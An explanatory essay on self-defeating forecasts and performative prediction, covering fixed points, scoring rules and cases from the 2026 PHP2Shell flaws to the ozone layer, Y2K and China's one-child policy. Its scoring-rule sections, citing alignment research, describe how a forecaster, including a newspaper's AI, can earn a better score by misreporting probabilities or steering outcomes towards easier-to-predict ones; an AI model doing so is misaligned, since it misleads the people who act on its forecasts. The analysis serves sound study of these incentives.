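# Pessimistic forecasts about technology and AI: whether they prevent themselves, and how they shape prediction and funding

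## What a self-defeating forecast is

A self-defeating forecast is a prediction that fails to come true because it was published. For example, someone predicts a disaster, people change their behaviour to avoid it, and it does not happen. Sociologists and philosophers have also called such predictions suicidal, self-frustrating or self-refuting. They are hard to study because the predicted disaster does not happen whether the warning worked or was a false alarm. This is a practical problem for technology, where a government or company that hears a frightening forecast has to decide how much to spend on a danger that the spending itself may remove.

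### Five steps from warning to prevention

A software scare in October 2026 shows how much has to go right for a forecast to defeat itself. Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI, had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server remotely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, somebody leaked details on 20 October, before the patches were ready. The PHP Foundation, which looks after the language, released the patches the next day. During those two days, people feared that attackers would soon seize large numbers of websites.

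People have to hear a forecast like that for it to defeat itself, and this one came with urgent official warnings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update at once or go offline until they could, and the US National Security Agency also pressed for immediate updates, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*.

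The people who hear the forecast then have to believe it. French public administrations and the University of Vienna took their own websites down, which is decent evidence that they did. This step had failed earlier. PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years and were not concerned at first, according to the account of their post-mortem in Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

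Belief in a forecast changes the outcome only if someone who holds it can act and does. The Foundation, with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, could write the patch, but only the people who ran servers could install it. There was no patch for servers on version 7.3 or earlier.

They also have to act in time. Patching surged for two days and then fell sharply. Nearly a week after disclosure, the scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one (Cybernews, *PHP exploitation in full force*, 2026). The second number is probably too high, since Linux distributions often add a fix without changing the version number.

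The remedy also has to work. In this case it did, for those who installed the patch. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that the maintainers called the patch the complete fix and said that changing a server's settings protects it only partly.

If any of these steps fails, the forecast does not prevent itself. Warnings did not protect someone whose server was still unpatched in late October, and arguably increased the danger, because attackers could read them too. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it.

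Even so, the mass takeover had not appeared by the last week of October. Information Age reported working attacks on decoy servers but no known breaches, though one expert cautioned that breaches usually surface weeks or months later. The warning may have helped, but a security researcher offered another explanation in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026): a standard memory protection makes the flaws hard to exploit remotely. If that protection is the main reason, the forecast was mostly wrong, and patching prevented less than it seems to have.

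### Defeated, weakened, fulfilled or simply wrong

The philosopher Matthew Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, distinguishes predictions whose publication is enough to flip them from true to false (or the reverse) from those whose publication only changes the odds. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to choose between them. Jones wins only if all ten tosses favor Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, which prompts 18 people who had not meant to vote to turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine votes and loses only if all ten tosses favor Smith. The announcement has raised Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1% to about 99.9% without guaranteeing a win.

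Forecasts of disaster divide in the same way. A self-defeating forecast prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened. A self-weakening forecast makes the disaster less likely but still possible. A self-fulfilling forecast, once published, helps cause the disaster it predicts. Writers use these terms loosely. A glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, *self fulfilling refuting prophecies*, applies "self-refuting" to any prophecy that makes itself less likely, which would include self-weakening forecasts.

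| Kind of statement | If it stays private | If people hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating forecast | The harm happens | The harm does not happen, because people reacted |
| Self-weakening forecast | The harm has some probability | The probability is lower, but above zero |
| Self-fulfilling forecast | The event is less likely, or would not happen | The event is likelier, or happens |
| Simply wrong forecast | The event does not happen | The event does not happen |
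| Self-contradictory statement | It cannot be true | It cannot be true |

Some invented numbers show why weakening is the safer claim. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps once it has passed the one before. The warning gets through all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Publishing it therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to about 34%, which makes it very useful. But even if the disaster doesn't happen, the warning probably wasn't the reason. The disaster would not have happened anyway in 50% of all cases, and the warning prevents it in only another 16%. The chance that the warning prevented it is therefore 16 in 66, or about one in four (assuming that warnings get through equally well whether or not the danger is real).

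A self-defeating forecast fails because people react to it, and would have come true if they had never heard it. It is hard to distinguish from a forecast that was wrong all along, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. People still argue over the year 2000 computer problem for this reason. Yotam Harel's *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) tries to get around the difficulty by comparing how well the theory behind a forecast predicted before and after people believed its forecasts. If it predicted well before and badly after, and people's reaction explains the misses, then the theory is self-defeating with respect to those people. If it was already predicting badly, their reaction is a poor explanation for its failure. This is a sensible check for things that can be forecast every year, such as crop prices, but it is much less help with a disaster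 that can happen only once.

Harel also requires people to react to the content of the prediction. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors find the prediction newsworthy and cover it, without believing or disbelieving it, and their coverage makes it false by pushing the total past the predicted figure. Harel's requirement excludes this case, but a definition based only on whether publication changed the outcome would include it.

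If publishing a forecast guarantees that the predicted event will not occur, the event's absence is equally likely whether the forecaster's theory was good or bad. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and, as Kopec points out, the absence is not evidence for or against the theory. People who mock a forecaster because a predicted disaster didn't happen are assuming that the forecast had no effect.

A forecast can defeat itself without contradicting itself. "Attackers will seize thousands of websites next week" could come true, and if it does not, the reason is what people did or the facts about the software. By contrast, "There are no true sentences" must be false if it is meaningful, because if it were true, there would be a true sentence.

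### Jonah and Merton

The oldest standard example is the biblical story of Jonah, who announces that God will destroy Nineveh. The inhabitants repent, and God spares them. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, used the story against writers who hoped to make the study of society as exact as astronomy. Publishing a prediction about people gives them a new motive that the prediction did not account for, whereas publishing the Nautical Almanack does not affect how the planets move.

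In Venn's account, Jonah may foresee everything correctly, including the repentance, and may even tell a friend in private. But he cannot announce the true outcome to the city, because if he had foretold repentance and escape, the people might never have repented. (A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is now called a fixed point, and Venn did not think Jonah had one available.) Jonah could instead have said what would follow in either case. A forecast states what the speaker expects to happen, while a warning states what will happen if nobody acts, so a warning can be accurate even if the thing never happens. Jonah's announcement was worded as a forecast but served as a warning, and the same is true of many announcements about technology.

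The American sociologist Robert K. Merton contributed most to the modern vocabulary. He discussed predictions that change their own outcome in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of social action, and coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings, and the run makes the rumour true. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset. He thought this made the process so persistent, because the prophet can point to the collapsed bank as proof of having been right all along.

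Merton covers the self-defeating forecast in a footnote. He calls it the "suicidal prophecy", a phrase Venn had already used, and says that it is important but does not discuss it further. Most later scholars have also left it aside. The sociologist Michael Biggs, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), notes that it has attracted little attention and excludes it for lack of space.

Biggs's account of self-fulfilling prophecies is still useful because it can be adapted to self-defeating forecasts. In his account, somebody believes that a thing is so and acts on the belief, and the action makes it so. Those involved then wrongly assume that the belief merely reflected the facts. With a self-defeating forecast, the action makes the belief false, and the natural mistake is to conclude that there was never any danger. King and Mertens, who write on the ethics of prediction, observe that self-fulfilling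 prophecies set off no error signal, because they come true. A self-defeating forecast does set one off, even when the forecaster was right about the danger.

### Harm and failure

People often confuse forecasts that a technology will work and do harm with forecasts that it will fail, either because it will not work or because it will not make money. A forecast of harm can defeat itself, because those who believe it have a reason to regulate the technology, repair it or decline to build it, which makes the harm less likely. Belief in a forecast of failure is instead a reason to withdraw money, time or talent, which makes the project more likely to fail, so the forecast can fulfil itself. Merton's bank is an example of a forecast of failure, as is his anxious student, who is convinced of failing an exam and spends the time worrying instead of studying.

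These tendencies have exceptions. Merton also describes two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms in defence and mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack, so the expectation helps to produce the war. Here a forecast of harm fulfils itself because the precautions increase the danger. Such a forecast can also fulfil itself when part of the audience wants the harm, as with the PHP flaws. On the other hand, some students who expect to fail will study. A forecast of harm defeats itself only if enough of the people who hear it want to avoid the harm and their actions make it less likely.

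A prediction that a technology will destroy a profession is harder to classify. For example, the prediction that translation software will destroy translation as a profession is a forecast of harm when applied to the software, since it says the software will work and translators will suffer. It is also a forecast of failure when applied to translation as a career, since it says the training will not pay. Both descriptions are fair, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

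Harel quotes a 1963 example from the philosopher Buck, in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little. Suppose, similarly, that colleges train 1,000 translators a year, and a forecaster announces that within five years there will be openings for only 600. Applicants believe it and only 500 enrol. All of them find work, perhaps at better pay than before. The applicants' decisions have defeated the prediction that new translators would be unable to find jobs, but have partly fulfilled the prediction that the profession would shrink.

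Other people may react to the forecast too. Clients who believe it may stop hiring translators before the software is any good, which would speed up the decline. A translators' union may win a law that requires a human to sign off on every contract, which would slow it. Harel argues that a prediction is self-defeating only in relation to particular people and their reaction, and this example supports him. "The profession is doomed" should therefore be treated as several predictions, distinguished by who believes it and what the belief gives them reason to do.

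The most extreme forecasts about AI are easier to classify as forecasts of harm or of failure. Advanced AI usually means systems that match or surpass human experts at most intellectual work and can carry out long tasks on their own. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of whole societies, up to human extinction. A prediction of catastrophe from misaligned AI is a forecast of harm, because it assumes the technology works extremely well. The prediction that AI companies will never earn back what they have spent is a forecast of failure, and investors who believe it can help make it true.

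## Can a published forecast of disaster be accurate?

A forecaster who expects people to act on a warning has to choose whether to report the risk before they hear it or the risk afterwards. A published forecast is accurate if it equals the probability of the outcome given that the forecast was published. By this standard, a private forecast that correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 40% may become inaccurate when it is published.

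Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and people do more to prevent it the more alarming the forecast is, so that publishing a forecast f changes the risk to 0.4 − 0.3f. Publishing 40% lowers the risk to 28%, which makes the forecast 12 percentage points too high. If the forecaster corrects it to 28%, people do less to prevent the disaster, and the risk rises to 31.6%. Publishing 31.6% lowers it to about 30.5%, and so on.

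The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that changed the outcome, so theory and statistics alone could never make it accurate (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In this example, though, a published forecast f is accurate if f = 0.4 − 0.3f, which gives f = 0.4/1.3, or about 30.8%.

| Published forecast | Risk after publication | Error |
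|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40 points too low |
| 28% | 31.6% | 3.6 points too low |
| 30.8% | 30.8% | None |
| 40% | 28% | 12 points too high |
| 100% | 10% | 90 points too high |

A forecaster who cared only about preventing a disaster, and whom people would believe whatever the forecast, would announce that the disaster was certain, even though that forecast would be inaccurate.

### Why an accurate number usually exists

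Grunberg and Modigliani gave a general answer to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon reached the same result that year in a paper on election forecasts. They found that a public prediction can come true even though it changes what people do, as long as the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with a drawing. Take a square with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 100%, and the resulting risk up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every point where the two are equal. Now draw the response as a line from the left edge to the right edge. It has to start on or above the diagonal, because no risk is below 0%, and end on or below it, because no risk is above 100%. Unless the pencil leaves the paper, the line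 must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is a fixed point. (With several numbers to forecast at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from topology.)

If more alarming forecasts always lead to less risk, at most one forecast can be accurate. Several different forecasts can be accurate when forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Given how people would respond to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, but depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast.

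Continuity matters because without it there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the risk is again 40%, but a government takes emergency measures that cut the risk to 5% whenever the published forecast is above 25%. A forecast of 25% or less is too low, because the risk stays at 40%, while anything above 25% is too high, because the risk falls to 5%. The closest possible forecast is 25%, which is 15 percentage points too low.

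*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the Unfolding Atlas blog, argues that some forecasts of disaster cannot be accurate because people's response to them changes the outcome. A reader replied that if the response is continuous, there is always a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after people respond to it. The reader added that the impossible cases are odd ones, such as predicting the half-marathon time of a friend who is determined to prove you wrong. The mathematics is right, but whether a real disaster resembles the friend's race depends on who is responding. Thousands of companies and households have different thresholds for action, so their combined response is likely to be fairly smooth, while a single government following a written rule can produce a sudden jump.

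Even then, the forecaster rarely knows the exact threshold. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 30%, the chance of emergency measures rises steadily as the published forecast rises through that range. The forecaster's own estimate of the risk falls smoothly from 40% to 5%, and it equals the published forecast at about 24.4%. Publishing that figure would accurately report what the forecaster believes, although the risk will be either 40% or 5% once the government has decided.

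A forecaster can also get round the jump by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated however abruptly people respond. Being calibrated means roughly that events given a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time. With the government's 25% rule, the forecaster could publish 25% in about 58% of cases and 26% in the rest, and the average forecast and average risk would both be about 25.4%. But every individual forecast would be badly wrong, since the risk is 40% after a forecast of 25% and 5% after a forecast of 26%. This kind of calibration also needs a long series of similar cases, so it is of little use to someone forecasting a single catastrophe. Perdomo adds that a forecaster can pass every such test while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

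A statistically correct public prediction may also not exist in more complicated settings. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of market exchange under uncertainty and found that this can happen even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data.

Still, the simple model suggests that most influential forecasts of harm should reduce the risk they describe without eliminating it. If the response grows gradually as the forecast risk rises, the accurate forecast is lower than the 40% risk without a forecast. It cannot be zero, because a forecast of zero would give nobody a reason to act and the risk would return to 40%. I expect the response to be gradual in most cases where many people have to act, but nobody has measured this response for a disaster that has not happened.

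### Finding the number

A forecaster can know that an accurate forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how much they will believe it, and that each degree of belief has its own fixed point. In the example with the gradual response, if people reacted only half as strongly, the accurate forecast would be 34.8% instead of 30.8%. A forecaster who understood the danger perfectly would still get the risk wrong if they misjudged how much people would believe them.

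Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem does not depend on a series of corrected forecasts getting closer and closer to the accurate one. Buck, who gave the example of the wheat glut, took that process to be the theorem's point, and they replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake. Suppose the risk starts at 60% and falls by 1.5 points for every point of the forecast, until it reaches zero. A forecast of 24% is accurate. But a forecaster who starts by publishing 60% will see the risk fall to zero, correct the forecast to zero, see the risk return to 60%, and go on like this forever.

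Machine learning researchers now study the same problem under the name performative prediction. Perdomo and three colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, dropped the standard assumption that a model's predictions do not affect the data it will later be used on. They distinguished two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that appear once it is in use. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest errors when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable one if the model affects the data weakly enough, just as repeated correction works in the gradual example and fails in the steep one.

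The distinction matters because a forecaster can reduce errors either by learning how the world works or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a stable model is relatively easy to recognise, since it only has to be the best fit to its own data. Recognising an optimal model requires knowing how the world would have responded to every alternative.

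*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples that show why accuracy is a poor measure of a forecast's usefulness when people act on it. One model predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can follow up with them and prevent it. The better the follow-up works, the less accurate the model seems. Another model predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from them. Some of these patients then die because of the prediction, which makes the model look highly accurate.

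### One forecast for each response

A forecaster can account for people's reactions to a forecast by making it conditional, with a separate probability for each possible response. If a government takes emergency measures whenever the forecast risk exceeds 25%, the forecaster would say that the risk is 40% without those measures and 5% with them. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government does after reading them.

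Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this is possible. For them, an ordinary forecast is correct if it is a fixed point. A conditional forecast has to meet two standards:

- It is observationally correct if it is right for every response that has some chance of happening once the forecast is out.
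- It is counterfactually correct if it is right for every response that then has no chance of happening.

A conditional forecast that meets both conditions is correct. The main illustration is a stylised Covid-19 forecast, in which officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. No single probability is accurate here, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is accurate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes conditional forecasts, giving future temperatures for several air pollution scenarios.

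Their Theorem 1 covers the case where we know which things influence which, but not how strongly. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response it is conditioned on. When this condition holds, the risk given a particular response is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. If the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, but it is not guaranteed.

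Forecasts often affect outcomes in ways that their conditions don't cover. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank could account for this by making a separate prediction for each interest rate. But customers may also learn which factors the model uses and change their payment habits to look safer, and separate predictions for each rate don't account for that. Similarly, in the PHP scare, a forecast of the number of break-ins with and without patching would also have reached attackers, who could have changed both numbers by attacking sooner.

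A similar problem arises when a hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. Suppose officials have secret intelligence about how serious a danger is. If they act after a mild forecast, they probably know something alarming, but after a frightening forecast they might act even without such knowledge. The risk given that they acted therefore differs between the two cases, even if the forecast affects events only by influencing whether they act.

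The forecaster can handle some side routes by adding them to the conditions, for instance by giving one probability if attackers notice and another if they don't. Boeken and colleagues allow for several conditions at once. But with five yes-or-no conditions, the forecaster must already estimate 32 probabilities, and few officials would read them all.

Conditional forecasts also leave out whether the disaster will happen, which most people want to know. To estimate the overall risk, the forecaster has to estimate how likely each response is, and the response may depend on the published estimate. If the government chooses the safer option whenever it sees the two conditional numbers, the overall risk is 5%, and the forecaster can say so. But if the government acts only when the overall number is above 25%, adding an overall forecast of 5% leads it to cancel the emergency measures, which makes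 the forecast false. Some Covid-19 modellers avoided this problem by forecasting only the next few weeks, too soon for new policies to make much difference, but that doesn't work for a warning meant to change policy.

The Unfolding Atlas essay nevertheless makes a good case for conditional forecasts of catastrophe. It suggests that some disagreement about risk, including the risk from AI, arises because people assume different responses to the danger without saying so. Stating the assumed response would at least show whether they disagree about the danger or about what people will do.

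### Why scoring can reward the wrong answer

Even a forecaster who knows the accurate probability may have a reason to publish a different one. The usual way to encourage honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score if they report what they believe. The most familiar is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. It works as intended when the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

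In the gradual example, the forecast with the best expected score is an exaggeration. The expected Brier score for a forecast f is 0.4 − 1.1f + 1.6f², which is lowest at f = 34.4%, but the risk after that forecast is only 29.7%. The gain over the accurate forecast of 30.8% is small (an expected score of 0.211 instead of 0.213). A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster gains both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. Exaggeration lowers the risk here, and a 30% risk is easier to score well on than a 31% risk because it is further from 50%.

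When the disaster is more likely than not, the incentive reverses, and the forecaster scores better by understating the risk, which makes the disaster more likely. If the risk without a forecast is 90% and the response is as strong as before, the accurate forecast is 69.2%, but the best-scoring forecast is 65.6%, which leaves the risk at 70.3%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one where an honest report scores better than any other when forecasts have no influence), there are cases with a single fixed point where the forecaster scores better by reporting something else. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen response, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged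 0.10. These were toy models with linear responses, so this figure shouldn't be applied to real forecasters.

They show that if a forecast has only two possible outcomes, and there is a known limit on how strongly it affects the outcome, a specially designed proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired. However, the reward for precision then varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might have to earn millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for the same precision near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the best-scoring report this accurate.

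The accuracy of a published forecast also depends heavily on how well the forecaster knows how people will respond to it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses forecasters who want to minimise squared errors and whose forecasts a policymaker uses to make decisions. Their best forecast is unbiased if they know exactly how the policymaker will react, but generally biased if they are unsure.

Conditional forecasts do not remove the problem. In an example adapted from Boeken and colleagues, one treatment works 50% of the time and another 25%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose the 50% treatment and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely puts that treatment at 20% leads the doctor to choose the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and expects a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.19.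 The false forecast does not hurt the score because nobody gets the treatment it was about. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how forecasts influence the choice of response, ordinary scoring rules cannot in general be relied on to reward correct conditional forecasts.

One of their two remedies is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person who acts on the forecast. In the medical example, the forecaster would earn more when the patient recovers, and so would have no reason to recommend the worse treatment. The forecaster can also earn a bonus for accuracy, as long as it is too small to make recommending a worse option profitable. This works if the person acting chooses the option that looks best in the forecast, and if someone can say in advance the smallest amount by which the options differ.

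The other remedy is to stop rewarding forecasters for easy questions. The expected Brier score is (p − f)², the forecaster's error, plus p(1 − p), the unavoidable uncertainty when the true probability is p. Boeken and colleagues estimate the second part from the results and subtract it. Only the error would then count in the gradual example, so 30.8% would again be the best forecast. But their estimate needs at least two results for each response that occurs. A hospital can easily provide these, but after one catastrophe a civilisation may be unable to provide a second result.

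### The response nobody made

Neither remedy can check the forecast for a response that did not happen. Suppose three forecasters agree that emergency measures would bring the risk of a disaster down to 5%, but put the risk without them at 6%, 40% and 90%. If the government takes the measures, a rule that scores only the forecast for the response the government chose gives all three the same score, whatever happens next. Yet they disagree about whether the measures cut the risk by 1, 35 or 85 percentage points, which is what the government most needed to know before paying for them.

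Boeken and colleagues discuss one way to test these numbers: give every response some chance of being chosen, and count the results of unlikely responses more heavily. This could work for decisions that come up often and where mistakes do little harm. A hospital could choose at random which of its lower-risk patients get a follow-up call, then see how many of the patients who weren't called came back. No government will decide at random whether to prevent a catastrophe. It can look at places that ignored a similar warning, but those places usually differ from the ones that acted in other respects, including how much danger they were in.

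## Did past warnings about technology prevent the harm?

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that people heeded the warning. Most of the world's computers kept working when the year 2000 began, and that February the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), subtitled "Crisis Averted". In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the money spent on preventing a crisis had been unproductive or misdirected. The lack of widespread computer failures is consistent with both views.

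Three questions help to separate a warning that worked from a false alarm:

- Did people respond on a large enough scale, and early enough, to prevent the harm?
- Did the warning cause the response, or would people have done the same anyway?
- What happened where people did not respond?

Only a place that ignored a warning can show whether the danger was real. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme because a rare neurological disease was more common among the vaccinated. Ford could have credited the programme when no epidemic came. But Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*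 reports that the strain did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even among people who had not been vaccinated.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence one such comparison provides. Suppose a warning is as likely to be false as true, and a real danger would strike an unprotected country four times out of five. If one country ignores the warning and is not harmed, the chance that the danger was real falls from 50% to about 17%. This assumes that the country was as exposed as the others and that nobody else's precautions protected it. At least one of those assumptions is doubtful in most of the cases below.

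### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere that would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most CFC propellants in 1978. In 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which with its later amendments ended most CFC production worldwide. Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine are now declining in the atmosphere.

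The warning clearly caused much of this. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from an environmental policy institute, charts the impact of the 1974 warning and call for a boycott alongside that of the 1987 signing. The spray-can bans came before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer, and were mostly due to the forecast. The later response is harder to attribute, because in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that the forecasts had not included. By 1987, governments therefore had visible damage to consider as well as a prediction.

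Researchers have had to simulate a world in which people kept using CFCs. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) ran a climate and chemistry model from 1974 to 2065, assuming that nobody had given an early warning and that CFC production had grown by 3% a year. In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's ozone is lost by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

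Newman and colleagues' model is strong evidence that the danger was real, because it reproduces past ozone and chlorine measurements well and a simpler model gave similar results. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the warning prevented, because, as they acknowledge, nobody can know how much CFC the world would have made. They assumed that production would grow 3% a year, which is slower than during the earlier boom but still multiplies production about fifteenfold by 2065.

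The scenario also assumes that people would keep making more CFCs every year while the ozone layer disappeared, which is hard to believe. Without Molina and Rowland, somebody would still have found the Antarctic hole, and people would probably have looked for the cause once a sixth of their ozone was gone. The warning itself prevented the extra damage that would have occurred if people had acted later. That is less than 67% of the ozone layer, but it could still be a lot because the main CFCs stay in the air for decades.

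The Montreal Protocol also prevented a harm that the original warning didn't cover. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in a later model described by Cosmos, the world would have warmed an extra 2.5°C by 2100 without the Protocol.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers and officials warned that power, banking and transport might fail together. Slate reports estimates of about $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending on repairs. Few people would have searched decades-old code for dates if nobody had warned them, so the warning easily passes the first two parts of the test. The fault was also real. After New Year 2000, a program at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

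Countries that did less to prepare for the Y2K bug also had few problems, which makes it harder to credit the warnings with preventing harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported in September 1999 that a US Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers. Russia's defence ministry had decided that it had no time to check every line of code, according to a Pentagon message described by Nextgov (1999). At a later congressional hearing covered by Computerworld, officials had to explain why Italy had had almost no problems, and one member asked why a winter storm that week had caused more inconvenience than the bug.

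Defenders of the spending had several answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare, even if their governments were quiet about it, and that the countries that started first paid more and then helped the others. That help is plausible, because a fix written for an American bank's software also works in Milan. If so, Italy had some protection, and its quiet New Year is weaker evidence about the danger. Smaller organisations also had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand for a week.

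The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, added that there had been more failures abroad than the press reported, because people were too embarrassed to talk about them (Deseret News). People could keep a botched payroll quiet, but not the kind of failure that had been feared, such as a week without electricity.

The comparison is mostly evidence about whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile. Repairing the systems that ran banks and power grids may well have been worth it, but the laggards' experience suggests that much of the remaining checking could have waited until something broke. The American government's own 30-page evaluation claimed success but concluded that "fix on failure" had been right for small businesses. Writing 25 years after the event, Quiggin complains in *Y2K* that almost nobody seriously studied how bad the problem was or which response made sense.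 A more careful answer would have needed records of which failures the repairs prevented, which most organisations had no reason to keep.

### Famine and the one-child policy

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed several million. Ehrlich cannot easily claim that the prediction failed because people heeded it, since he forecast that the famines would come whatever crash programmes anyone started.

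The Green Revolution was a sufficient response, but it started long before Ehrlich's book came out. It spread high-yielding wheat and rice, along with fertiliser and irrigation, and raised harvests across much of Asia and Latin America. The plant scientist Norman Borlaug began breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944, and by 1956 the country was growing enough wheat for itself. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. An American official named the Green Revolution in March 1968, shortly before the book came out.

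Ehrlich's warning, the most famous one, therefore came too late to help prevent famine. Older fears of hunger probably did help, since they helped persuade the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for Borlaug's work, and India bought the seed during a severe drought.

Forecasts of overpopulation also contributed to China's one-child limit, which became national policy in 1980. Song Jian, an engineer who worked on missile guidance, learned about European population models on a trip in 1978 and built similar ones at home. His models projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that these projections made a strict limit look like a scientific necessity. They were not the only cause, since party leaders were already pressing couples to stop at one child.

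The response was easily large enough. In 1983 alone, Chinese officials recorded more than 20 million sterilisations and about 14 million abortions, many of them forced. The one-child limit and parents' preference for sons later raised the number of boys born to around 118 for every 100 girls.

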